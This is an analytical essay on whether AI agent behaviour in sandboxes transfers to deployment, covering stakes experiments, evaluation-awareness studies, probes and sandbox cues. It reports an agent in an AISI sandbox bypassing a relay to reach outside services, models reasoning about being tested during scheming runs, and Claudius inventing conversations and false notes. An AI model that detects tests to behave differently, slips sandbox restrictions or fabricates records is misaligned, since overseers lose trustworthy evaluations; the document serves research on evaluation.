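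Fitzgerald found cases in which hypothetical stakes changed average behaviour and treatment effects by different amounts. He reanalysed a dictator game in which the money started in either the dictator's own envelope or the other player's. Unpaid dictators transferred about 9 percentage points more than paid ones, but the effect of starting the money in the dictator's envelope was about 10 points lower without payment. In a study of yogurt purchases, hypothetical stakes raised the share of people who bought by 18 points. The effect of showing the shop in virtual reality differed by only 5 points between hypothetical and real stakes, with a margin of error far larger than that.

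The 10-point estimate in the dictator game is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but payment may still have changed the effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −20 to +1, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one twice as large as the estimate. Fitzgerald points out that it would be inconsistent to take the 9-point shift in average transfers seriously and dismiss the 10-point estimate merely because it is less precise. Such interactions are hard to measure. By his figures, detecting one that is half the size of a treatment's main effect takes eight times as many observations as detecting the main effect.

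To show that two settings are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the buying agent pays in 95 of 100 sandbox purchases and in 90 of 100 real ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the shortfall extends to about 12 points. If the firm can tolerate a shortfall of at most 3 points, it needs about 400 purchases in each setting to rule out a larger one, even if both observed rates are 95%.

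### What changes when the subject is a model

Some problems with human experiments do not arise with agents. Studies of agents do not rely on volunteers, who may differ from people who decline to take part, and a firm can test the same agent it plans to deploy. But researchers still choose which models to study, and a small, cheap model may not behave like the larger one a firm uses.

A model also has no memory of signing up for a study, travelling to a laboratory or receiving a fee, unless that information is in its context. Researchers can give a model exactly the same choice hundreds of times and then change a single sentence of the prompt. They cannot do this with a person, who remembers the previous attempt.

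Scrutiny is still a problem in tests of models. No experimenter is in the room, but the text can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, is the counterpart of a person's awareness of being watched.

The artificial framing of laboratory studies also remains in tests of models. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models instructions from an experiment with villagers in India. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The prompt includes a welcome to a "study of decision-making", a promise of cash paid in private after the experiment, an explanation of why a low offer could earn the most money, and an instruction to answer with a single number.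 An agent deployed to buy goods would not receive such a prompt, and it could do more than name a number. For example, it could ask the seller for another week to pay.

Wording affects people as well. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which players' willingness to cooperate depended heavily on whether the game was called "Community" or "Wall Street". Those names suggest different norms, but Polachek and colleagues found that models can respond to a sentence that adds almost nothing. Their prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When they repeated that request near the end, seven of the ten models made higher offers in the ultimatum game.

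Models' training data also includes accounts of the experiments in which they take part. Before making an offer in the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally." It then wrote that proposers in many experiments offer around 30–40% to avoid rejection, and used those figures to work out its own offer. An economics student might do the same, but researchers can recruit people who have never heard of the game, while it is much harder to find a capable model that wasn't trained on accounts of it. If a model's generosity in the game comes partly from such accounts, it may not show up in a purchase of printer paper, which doesn't resemble a well-known experiment.

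### How models respond to described stakes

The experiment in India tested whether people become less generous when more money is at stake. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from less than two hours of local wages to about 1,600 hours. As the sum grew, people tended to offer a smaller share of it. Polachek and colleagues described the same sums to the models, added a sum of 200,000 rupees, and asked each model 150 times under each condition.

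Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the stakes rose. The other models' offers went up and down or stayed roughly flat. Average offers ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1, compared with 19% for people. Telling a model that it already owned 493 rupees reduced offers in nine of the ten models, although the original study found no significant effect of wealth on people. Half of the models gave away more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer, than in the ultimatum game. Newer models have since replaced all ten and may handle these games better.

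*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* used more recent models and a stricter test in its prisoner's dilemma experiment. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation, each trying to keep its own total penalty low. In any single round, each copy does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers multiplied all penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in total, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Multiplying every penalty by the same number is like switching from dollars to cents, so it should not change the choices of a player who cares only about the penalties.

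As mentioned earlier, the models' behaviour changed nonetheless. The researchers also gave each agent a one-line personality, either cooperative or selfish, and the effect of that line depended on the size of the numbers as well:

| Model | Cooperation rate, lowest to highest across scales | Effect of the "cooperative" line, two smallest scales | Effect of the "cooperative" line, other scales |
|---|---|---|---|
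| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% to 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

The effect is the cooperation rate with the "cooperative" line in the prompt minus the rate with the "selfish" line. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The study doesn't establish why. Some models may have misunderstood which option was cooperative, and the study's checks don't rule this out because they confirm only that the games were scored correctly.

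Cooperation shifted most among the small penalties, and going from ordinary to very large penalties had no consistent effect across models. For these models, a sandbox that scores outcomes in fractions of a point could therefore be more misleading than one that uses $400 where the real purchase costs $40. Within each model, the size of the shift also differed between languages by a factor of about two. The templates may account for part of this difference, because the Chinese and Arabic versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward.

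These experiments, like the earlier tests that removed or enlarged the stated payments in an economic choice task, show that described stakes can influence models. The effects often differ from model to model and make little economic sense.

None of these studies compares described stakes with paid ones. They changed numbers and sentences in a prompt, but no model's choices moved real money. Every condition corresponds to the unpaid group in the £5 dictator game, and none corresponds to the paid group. The comparison with Indian villagers can't isolate the effect of payment either, because the villagers received real rupees and the models did not. Any difference between them could come from the payment, the kind of subject, or both.

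If a paid group were added with the same prompts as the unpaid group, and payment was made only after the model's last output, the experiment would confirm only the first two premises of the argument for transfer. A useful version would have to put some sign of the payment in the model's input, such as an account balance it can check or a seller's complaint about not being paid. Agents trading with real money can receive such signs.

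It is also unclear whose money should count as the stakes. In Levitt and List's formula, W is the decision-maker's own wealth, but the buying agent has none, and the $40 belongs to the firm. The agent's closest human counterpart is an employee spending an employer's money, whose situation differs from that of a dictator-game player deciding how much of £5 to keep.

### Measuring transfer in agents and people

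None of these studies measures transfer for agents and people side by side. Polachek and colleagues compare how models and people behave in one kind of experiment, but not whether either behaves the same way outside it. GPT-5.1 offered more than twice the share that the villagers did, but if it made equally generous offers in deployment, the finding would transfer perfectly. The claim that agent findings transfer better than human ones therefore rests on argument, and these studies don't test it.

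The indistinguishability argument is strongest where researchers can control what an agent reads more completely than they can control what a person knows. It is weaker for stakes and wording, to which models can be very sensitive. Whether the control or the sensitivity matters more probably depends on the task and on how carefully researchers built the sandbox.

A direct test would need four groups doing the same task: people in a laboratory, people in the field, agents in a sandbox and agents in deployment. List's card experiment provides a design for the first two. Suppose human sellers delivered fair value 80% of the time in the laboratory and 60% at the card show, while selling agents did so 90% of the time in the sandbox and 85% in deployment. The laboratory result would be 20 points too high and the sandbox result 5 points too high, so the error would be 15 points smaller for agents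 in that task. This difference is the kind of interaction Fitzgerald warns about, between the setting and the kind of subject, so the test would need large samples. The human half would be harder to run because it requires sellers who don't know they are being studied, whereas a firm can record every real sale its agent makes.

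## The objection that the text gives the sandbox away

An agent that learns about the world only through text may still be able to tell a test from a real job, just as a person who learned about the world only through letters could tell a friend's letter from an advertisement. According to this objection, the third premise of the argument for transfer is false because sandboxes do not supply the same contexts as deployment, and a model can notice the difference.

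The objection is strongest when it explains why sandbox text differs from deployment text. People write tests so that they can score the answers, so they choose tasks with checkable results, state the rules in full, leave out whatever doesn't affect the score, and make up the names and dates. These habits leave traces, which a language model is well equipped to detect because its training consists largely of predicting text. One trace is enough for the agent to recognize the sandbox, so the builder has to remove them all. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. If the invented sellers all write in the same tidy English, they will still do so in another thousand simulated purchases, and the resulting payment rate will be precise but may be wrong for deployment.

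### Cues that mark a test

Exam-like wording and layout are the best-studied cues. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists three that Needham, Edkins and colleagues found earlier: vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests how much depends on layout alone. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, then applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). The probe had been trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When Devbunova made the requests sound academic but kept their layout,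 it labelled almost none of them as tests.

Models' own answers show a similar dependence on format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, which present both tests and real requests in exam and casual formats, no model did better than 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell to 0.508 from 0.676 on the chats.

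Other cues come from the simulated world itself. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat, built on a simulator called BioSim. In early runs, the agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation, and their reports named the details that had led them to that conclusion:

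| What the agent noticed | Habdank's correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero on the first shift, because the plant had never run | Run the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Timestamps that counted up from zero | Use realistic calendar dates |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Use the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift with the same timestamp | Advance the clock slightly with each tool call |
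| Sensor names and reporting conventions typical of BioSim | Hide the conventions and give the equipment realistic names |
| Program files outside the agent's folder that described the test | Restrict the agent to its own folder |

Habdank also fixed plain errors, such as crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments and displayed units that disagreed with the controls.

A correction can introduce a new cue. Habdank's corrected clock moves forward with each tool call, and some agents in *Trilemma* recognized the simulation from that same pattern. A more convincing clock would also have to run between calls, at a speed that suits the work. After all the corrections, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three of the agents' written reports across 672 runs. But some of the models also return a record of their reasoning, and Habdank found a different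 result there.

### An agent that went looking

In these cases, the agents came across the cues while working, but an agent that can run commands can also search for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. At first, the sandbox blocked all outside network access except through internal relays to language models.

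According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and in security certificates. It used a username in another settings file to find an employee's full name, and worked out the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. A single request to an internal service returned the names of over a thousand models that AISI had trained for its experiments, and the agent used these to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. It combined these findings with what it already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

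After each round, AISI tried to hide more, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a relay to conceal its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to outside services and read their certificates, which again contained the institute's name. AISI doubts that removing as much detail as possible would solve the problem, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. A purchasing agent at a real firm might find last year's invoices and a half-finished order in its folders, so a computer containing only one supplier and one unpaid bill looks staged.

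Because AISI told the agent to look, the experiment measures what an agent can discover, not how often one would try. If the buying agent has only a payment tool and a message box, it could not read a certificate at all. A software agent opens settings files and runs commands as part of its ordinary work, so it could come across some of these details without searching for them. This makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because an agent with broad tools partly decides which text it will read. A sandbox can match deployment whenever the agent only exchanges messages, but fail to match it when the agent lists the files on its computer.

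### How well current models tell tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues reported the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them to classify each one. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

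*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method for newer models. It used 746 trajectories, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions that developers published and chats that people shared. Twelve models acted as judges. A judge reads a trajectory and answers several questions about it, and the trajectory's score is the share of those answers that point to an evaluation. The judge's AUROC measures how well these scores separate tests from real use.

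Whether a model recognises a test may depend on the question it is asked. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions. Seventeen ask directly whether the interaction was a test or real work, and three ask indirectly, for instance whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally. For each judge, they set aside a fifth of the trajectories, tried all 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions, and kept the set that best separated tests from real use. Using instead a fixed set that Needham and colleagues had chosen for one OpenAI model lowered some judges' AUROC by up to 0.08.

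The twelve judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest in each family scored highest:

| Judges | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) | 0.76, then 0.88 and 0.89 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4) | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.76, 0.87 |
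| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The Anthropic models in the comparison differ in size as well as age, since Haiku is the company's small model, but the OpenAI and Google figures show the same trend. All twelve judges date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models may well score higher.

A second experiment exposed a flaw in this kind of measurement. Six models each supplied transcripts of real coding sessions, and the same six rated how much every transcript resembled real use. Since all the transcripts came from real use, the ratings should not have depended on which model wrote them, but the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. All six judges gave the highest ratings to the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues traced most of the effect to the models' writing styles and little of it to the tasks. The effect persisted when each judge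 rewrote up to nine of the last messages in its own style.

This variance is mostly a nuisance for the transfer argument. An agent reads its own earlier messages in both the sandbox and deployment, so the writer doesn't change. When Li and colleagues corrected for the writer, AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six judges where they could make the correction. The uncorrected figures therefore probably understate how well those judges separate tests from real use by their own family of models.

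Even a good judge doesn't apply one stable definition of a test. In one trajectory, the task was to make a spreadsheet of a business's profits and losses, and the prompt added, "We will also grade your final message". Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading as clear evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 called the task practical on the grounds that real work also has review criteria. GPT-5.4 also contradicted itself on transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work. When asked about the motive, it almost never answered that it was to measure the model's performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always answered that they came from a benchmark.

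### From a detection score to a distance

A detection score reveals something about the text as well as about the judge. If a judge can separate two pools of transcripts, the pools must differ, and the AUROC puts a lower limit on the total variation distance d between them. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved the relation for texts by machines and by people, but it holds for any two distributions. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, states it as follows, with A for the AUROC of any classifier:

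$$A \le \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

To see where the formula comes from, imagine the arrangement that is easiest for the judge. A share d of the test transcripts could only be tests, a share d of the real ones could only be real, and the remainder of each pool looks exactly like the remainder of the other. Now draw one transcript from each pool. The judge has to guess only if both are lookalikes, which happens with probability (1 − d)², and it guesses wrong half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 1 − (1 − d)²/2, which is the right-hand side of the formula written differently. Solving for d gives

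$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

For an AUROC of 0.89, this is 1 − √0.22, or about 0.53. The other scores give these limits:

| Judge and material | AUROC | d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, exam format controlled (Nayan and colleagues) | 0.622 | 0.13 |
| Best open model, chat transcripts (Nayan and colleagues) | 0.714 | 0.24 |
| Weakest judges in EvalDetectBench | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Best model, all transcripts (Needham and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
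| Strongest judge in EvalDetectBench | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Best model, agent transcripts (Needham and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.68 |

With d at 0.53, similarity of the text guarantees very little. If the buying agent pays in 95% of sandbox runs, the bound allows a rate as low as 42% in deployment. The actual rate may be no lower than in the sandbox, because a model can detect a test and pay anyway. Only experiments that measure the model's behaviour can show whether it does.

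The limit of 0.53 is also specific to EvalDetectBench's transcript pools. Its tests are mostly short questions and answers, while its real material includes many long coding sessions, so part of the distance reflects a difference in subject. Li and colleagues caution that public transcripts probably do not match any provider's real traffic. A firm that wants to know d for its buying agent would have to compare simulated purchases with real ones. It should also cut the transcripts off just before the payment, because a judge given the complete transcript may rely on text that came after the agent's choice.

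A low score, on the other hand, would not reassure the firm much. Nayan and colleagues found that models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance on the same chats that Qwen3-14B separated moderately well. The distance between the pools was the same for both, and the small models simply failed to see it. For the same reason, human readers can establish a lower limit as well as a model can. Devbunova gives the best human AUROC in Needham and colleagues' study as about 0.92, which puts d at 0.6 or more for the transcripts those readers saw. (Nayan and colleagues cite a lower human score, 0.819, as the baseline for their chats.)

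Small differences also add up when an agent reads a lot of text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows how the distance grows with the number of samples. Suppose 40% of the prices in a sandbox are round numbers, compared with 30% in real catalogues. One price reveals almost nothing. Over 600 independent prices, however, a reader who calls the setting a sandbox whenever more than 35% are round will be wrong at most 5% of the time in either setting. The general result is

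$$d_n \ge 1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

where δ is the distance for one text and n is the number of independent texts. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.55 after 300 texts and 0.90 after 600. The replies in a real job depend on one another, so these figures are only a guide. But they complement the earlier result on long runs, in which small mismatches weakened the guarantee of equal behaviour. Here, the mismatches make the two settings positively easy to tell apart.

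### Recognising a test when nobody asks

Defenders of the transfer argument can reply that these studies do not measure whether an agent notices a test while it is working. A judge receives a complete transcript and is asked where it came from. The buying agent receives a delivery notice and has a bill to pay, and nothing prompts it to consider whether the seller exists. Li and colleagues themselves treat detection on request as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

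This reasoning depends on the judge answering honestly. A model that pretended not to recognise tests would score below its real ability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked for this. The reasoning also depends on the question itself not improving the score, and Nguyen and colleagues object that a question about testing already suggests a test. AUROC gives partial protection because it depends only on how the transcripts rank. The ranking stays the same if the question makes every transcript seem slightly more test-like, but it can change if the question affects some transcripts more than others.

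Spontaneous mention is much rarer in some settings. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times each. GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 0, for no sign that the model thought it was being tested, to 3, for changing its strategy because of the test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers scored 0. Most of the others scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs, and no more than 0.2% of any model's answers contained explicit signs. GPT-5.4 was instructed to choose the lower rating when in doubt, so the true share of answers with signs of awareness may be somewhat higher.

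These were single questions to mid-sized models. In some safety tests of larger models, the models often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested. The defenders' reply is therefore stronger for an ordinary purchase than for a scenario designed to tempt the agent into wrongdoing.

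A second reply is that much of the separation in open models comes from exam format, which a simulated purchase doesn't need to have. With format controlled, the best score implies only that the distance is at least 0.13. This suggests that a builder can remove a good part of the difference with little effort. But Nayan and colleagues tested mostly models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model might still tell the same prompts apart by other cues.

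### What models register without mentioning it

However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. In all six models, the scores separated real chats from the honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation between a prompt's score and the rating of the answer stayed between -0.19 and 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

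A model's failure to mention the difference is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected it. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, models could even stop answering correctly while still encoding the information. Rewording a set of questions about whether the model was under oversight reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still separated the reworded questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

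A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model is aware of it. Activations also contain information about a text's language and punctuation, and much of what they contain may not affect what the model does. Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence that their direction affects what models write. When they pushed the activations of three models towards the evaluator end during writing, the average rating for mentioning a test rose. The largest increase, on a scale from 0 to 3, was about 0.7 points for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B.

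Probes can also pick up the wrong feature, as Devbunova found with her rewritten requests. Her first probe wrongly labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on tests and real requests in both exam and casual format, mislabelled only 7.2%. It also recognised all the casually worded tests, while the first probe had missed them all. However, the prompts she used to train and check the probes came from the same few datasets, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

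Studies of safety tests also differ in their results, perhaps for related reasons. Nguyen and colleagues found that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B labelled 37% to 100% of prompts as test-like across four sets of deception tests. Devbunova's two probes, on a smaller Llama model, labelled none of the prompts from two collections of harmful requests as tests. Unlike an elaborate story about insider trading, a blunt request for something harmful resembles what some real users write. But the prompts may not fully explain the difference, because the probes and models differed too.

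Anthropic has tried a more direct approach, translating a model's activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that in a test of whether Claude destroys files while writing code, the translations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the research paper on the method, describes similar cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that independent methods supported the findings.

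The rate in real use is the most useful figure for judging transfer. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, the translations indicated an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but on under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. Because these rates differ by at least 25 percentage points, the distance between the two pools is at least 0.25. As in EvalDetectBench, part of that distance may come from the subject, since a coding problem differs from an average chat. Claude may also have recognised some of these well-known problems from training, which could not happen with purchases that a firm had invented for its own sandbox.

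## The objection from tools, memory, payments and time

A second objection is that even if the buying agent cannot recognise the sandbox when it decides whether to pay, the test leaves out most of what a real payment sets off. Real payments lead to bank records, complaints and repeat orders, which change what the agent reads in later sessions. They also leave people better or worse off, whereas nobody gains or loses money in a sandbox.

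This objection accepts that the agent learns about consequences only through text, but denies that a sandbox supplies the same text as deployment for long enough. Defenders of the transfer argument can reply in each case that whatever eventually reaches the agent is text, so the sandbox builder can write it into the context. That is right in principle, but somebody has to know what to write, and finding out can take more work than the rest of the test.

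### A week after the $40

The agent pays the seller on Monday, and the payment tool confirms the transfer in both the sandbox and deployment. In deployment, the bank then holds the money for a fraud check.

| Day | What the deployed agent reads | What the agent in a simple sandbox reads |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Transfer of $40 completed" | The same line |
| Tuesday | A bank record that lists the $40 as "under review" | A bank record with no trace of the payment |
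| Wednesday | A complaint from the seller, who has received nothing | Nothing |
| Thursday | A manager's question about the complaint, after which the agent saves a note: "Seller says we did not pay" | Nothing |
| Next Monday | The saved note, and a seller who wants the money before delivery | No notes, and a seller who offers the usual terms |

The trajectories first differ on Tuesday, when each agent reads its bank record. The sandbox still measured the first Monday's choice correctly, because both agents had read the same text up to that point. A week later, the agents face what the firm would call the same decision, but they have read different text. If the agents had withheld the money, the bank records would have matched, because no money would have left either account, and the trajectories would have first differed at the complaint.

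The mismatch grows with every purchase. Suppose each real purchase has an independent 5% chance of leaving a complaint in the agent's notes, while every sandbox run starts without one. Before the second purchase, the total variation distance d between the two settings is at least 0.05. Before the twenty-first, 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, of deployed agents have at least one complaint in their notes, so d is at least 0.64. If the agent pays in 95% of sandbox runs, the minimum payment rate that the bound guarantees for the twenty-first real purchase is at most 31%. The agent may well keep paying 95% of the time, but a test of first purchases can't show that.

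### Tools that look things up and tools that act

How much a sandbox leaves out depends on what the agent's tools do. A read-only action, such as checking the price of printer paper, retrieves information without changing it. The agent or the firm can undo a reversible action, such as placing an order that the supplier will cancel on request. Nobody can undo an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

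A sandbox can simulate a read-only tool almost entirely by returning the right text, because using the tool has few other effects. One such effect is that a search query reveals to the website's owner what the searcher wants. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, an informal experiment with a simulated internet, ruled out even read-only access to the real internet because an agent could leak information through its requests.

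Reversible actions also require consistent records, so that a cancelled order leads to a refund. Whether an action is reversible can depend on timing and other people. A supplier will cancel an order only before it ships, and $40 sent to the wrong seller comes back only if that seller returns it.

A sandbox can easily fake the text an agent sees right after an irreversible action, such as "email sent", but the later consequences are harder to fake because they spread through people outside the sandbox. Firms may also handle such actions differently in deployment, for instance by requiring a person's approval. A sandbox that lets the agent pay without approval would then reveal mistakes that the approver would have caught, but it would miss any carelessness that comes from expecting someone else to check.

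In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran a small pilot in which four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The tools were a web search, a calculator, a reader for approved files and a Python interpreter in a restricted environment. Gurram counted how often an agent invented a result, meaning it gave a confident answer when no tool call had succeeded.

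The agents invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Gurram decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 10 percentage points as negligible. The 95% interval for the pooled difference was within that margin, running from 5.6 points lower with real tools to 1.2 points higher. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rate fell from 23.8% with simulated tools to about 15% with real ones, and the 95% interval included drops as large as 17.2 points, so the data do not establish equivalence for that model.

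This agreement supports transfer less than it appears to. Real and simulated tools can affect an agent differently only once they return something, and an invented result usually means no tool was called. In 33 pairs of runs, the agent invented a result with one kind of tool but not the other. In 23 of those pairs, the runs diverged over whether to call a tool, before any tool had run. GPT-4.1's gap may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs. The pilot also used the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which newer models have long since replaced, and none of its tools could spend money or contact anyone.

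Elsewhere in the same study, changing the harness had a far larger effect than switching from simulated to real tools had in the pilot. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs when it had to write the calls in a format described in the prompt, and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format. A firm that connects its sandbox to real tools but tests with a different harness from the one it deploys may leave the larger difference in place.

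The defenders' reply works well for read-only tools. A firm can record what the real tools return and replay it, which takes little effort until the agent requests something nobody recorded. For reversible actions, some suppliers offer test accounts that track orders without shipping anything. Otherwise the firm has to build that record-keeping itself, which makes results harder to reproduce. Gurram's simulated weather service always gave the same answer to the same request, but his simulated calendar did not because agents in other sessions were also changing it. For irreversible actions, the sandbox can supply the text that follows the action, but the firm has to estimate the harm separately.

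### What the agent carries into the next session

Persistent memory, the notes or records an agent carries from one session to the next, lets past actions affect later ones. Those the agent deals with may keep records too. A seller who remembers an unpaid bill can warn other sellers or demand payment in advance, and a buyer known for paying on time may get better terms.

A test that ends after one payment removes the practical reason to care about any of this. Withholding payment saves the firm $40 once. Suppose that the seller then refuses all further orders, that each order would have been worth $15 to the firm, and that after any order there is a probability q of another. The expected loss is

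$$15\,(q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots) = \frac{15\,q}{1-q}$$

Cheating saves the firm $40. It loses the firm $60 of future business if q is 0.8 but only $15 if q is 0.5, so cheating is profitable only in the second case. In a one-session sandbox, q is zero unless the prompt suggests otherwise.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small but real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. The full history was too long for its context, so it had tools for saving persistent notes, for example on its balances and expected cash flow.

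Claudius had notes but did not reliably learn from its mistakes. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, because staff made up nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Researchers who ended a test at the announcement would have concluded that Claudius accepts correction.

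Stored notes can also be false. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the company that helped run the shop. It then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team said someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and returned to normal, so the false record may have helped. But a false record that the firm had already paid the seller would leave the seller without the money. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode and warns against generalising from a single case.

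Gurram's main experiment shows that one error can persist even within a session. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one detail with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The agent could notice the error only from the tool's reply. Agents failed 286 of the 516 tasks they had completed correctly without this interference. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail. These agents still had the original request in their context, whereas an agent that finds a wrong value in last month's notes may have nothing to compare it with.

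Better records seem to have helped the shop. Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes adding a customer database, reminders and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. But Anthropic also moved to newer models and rewrote the instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from memory.

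The defenders' reply works well for memory because the agent's notes are already text. The firm can copy the deployed agent's notes into the sandbox and test how that agent handles its next purchase. But the copy may expose customers' private information, and it is less useful for testing a new model, which would have acted differently and written different notes. To see what notes a new model would accumulate, the firm has to simulate the whole history. A thousand runs of 21 purchases require 21,000 simulated purchases and yield only 1,000 observations of the twenty-first purchase.

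Some sandboxes already do this on a small scale. GovSim and the Energy Society run for many rounds, so researchers can use them to study reputation and retaliation within a run. Researchers can't use them to study what happens when an agent returns to the same partners with a month of its own notes.

### Deals that people honoured and deals that they did not

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave each of 69 employees a Claude agent with a $100 budget to trade real goods for one week. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over Slack without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

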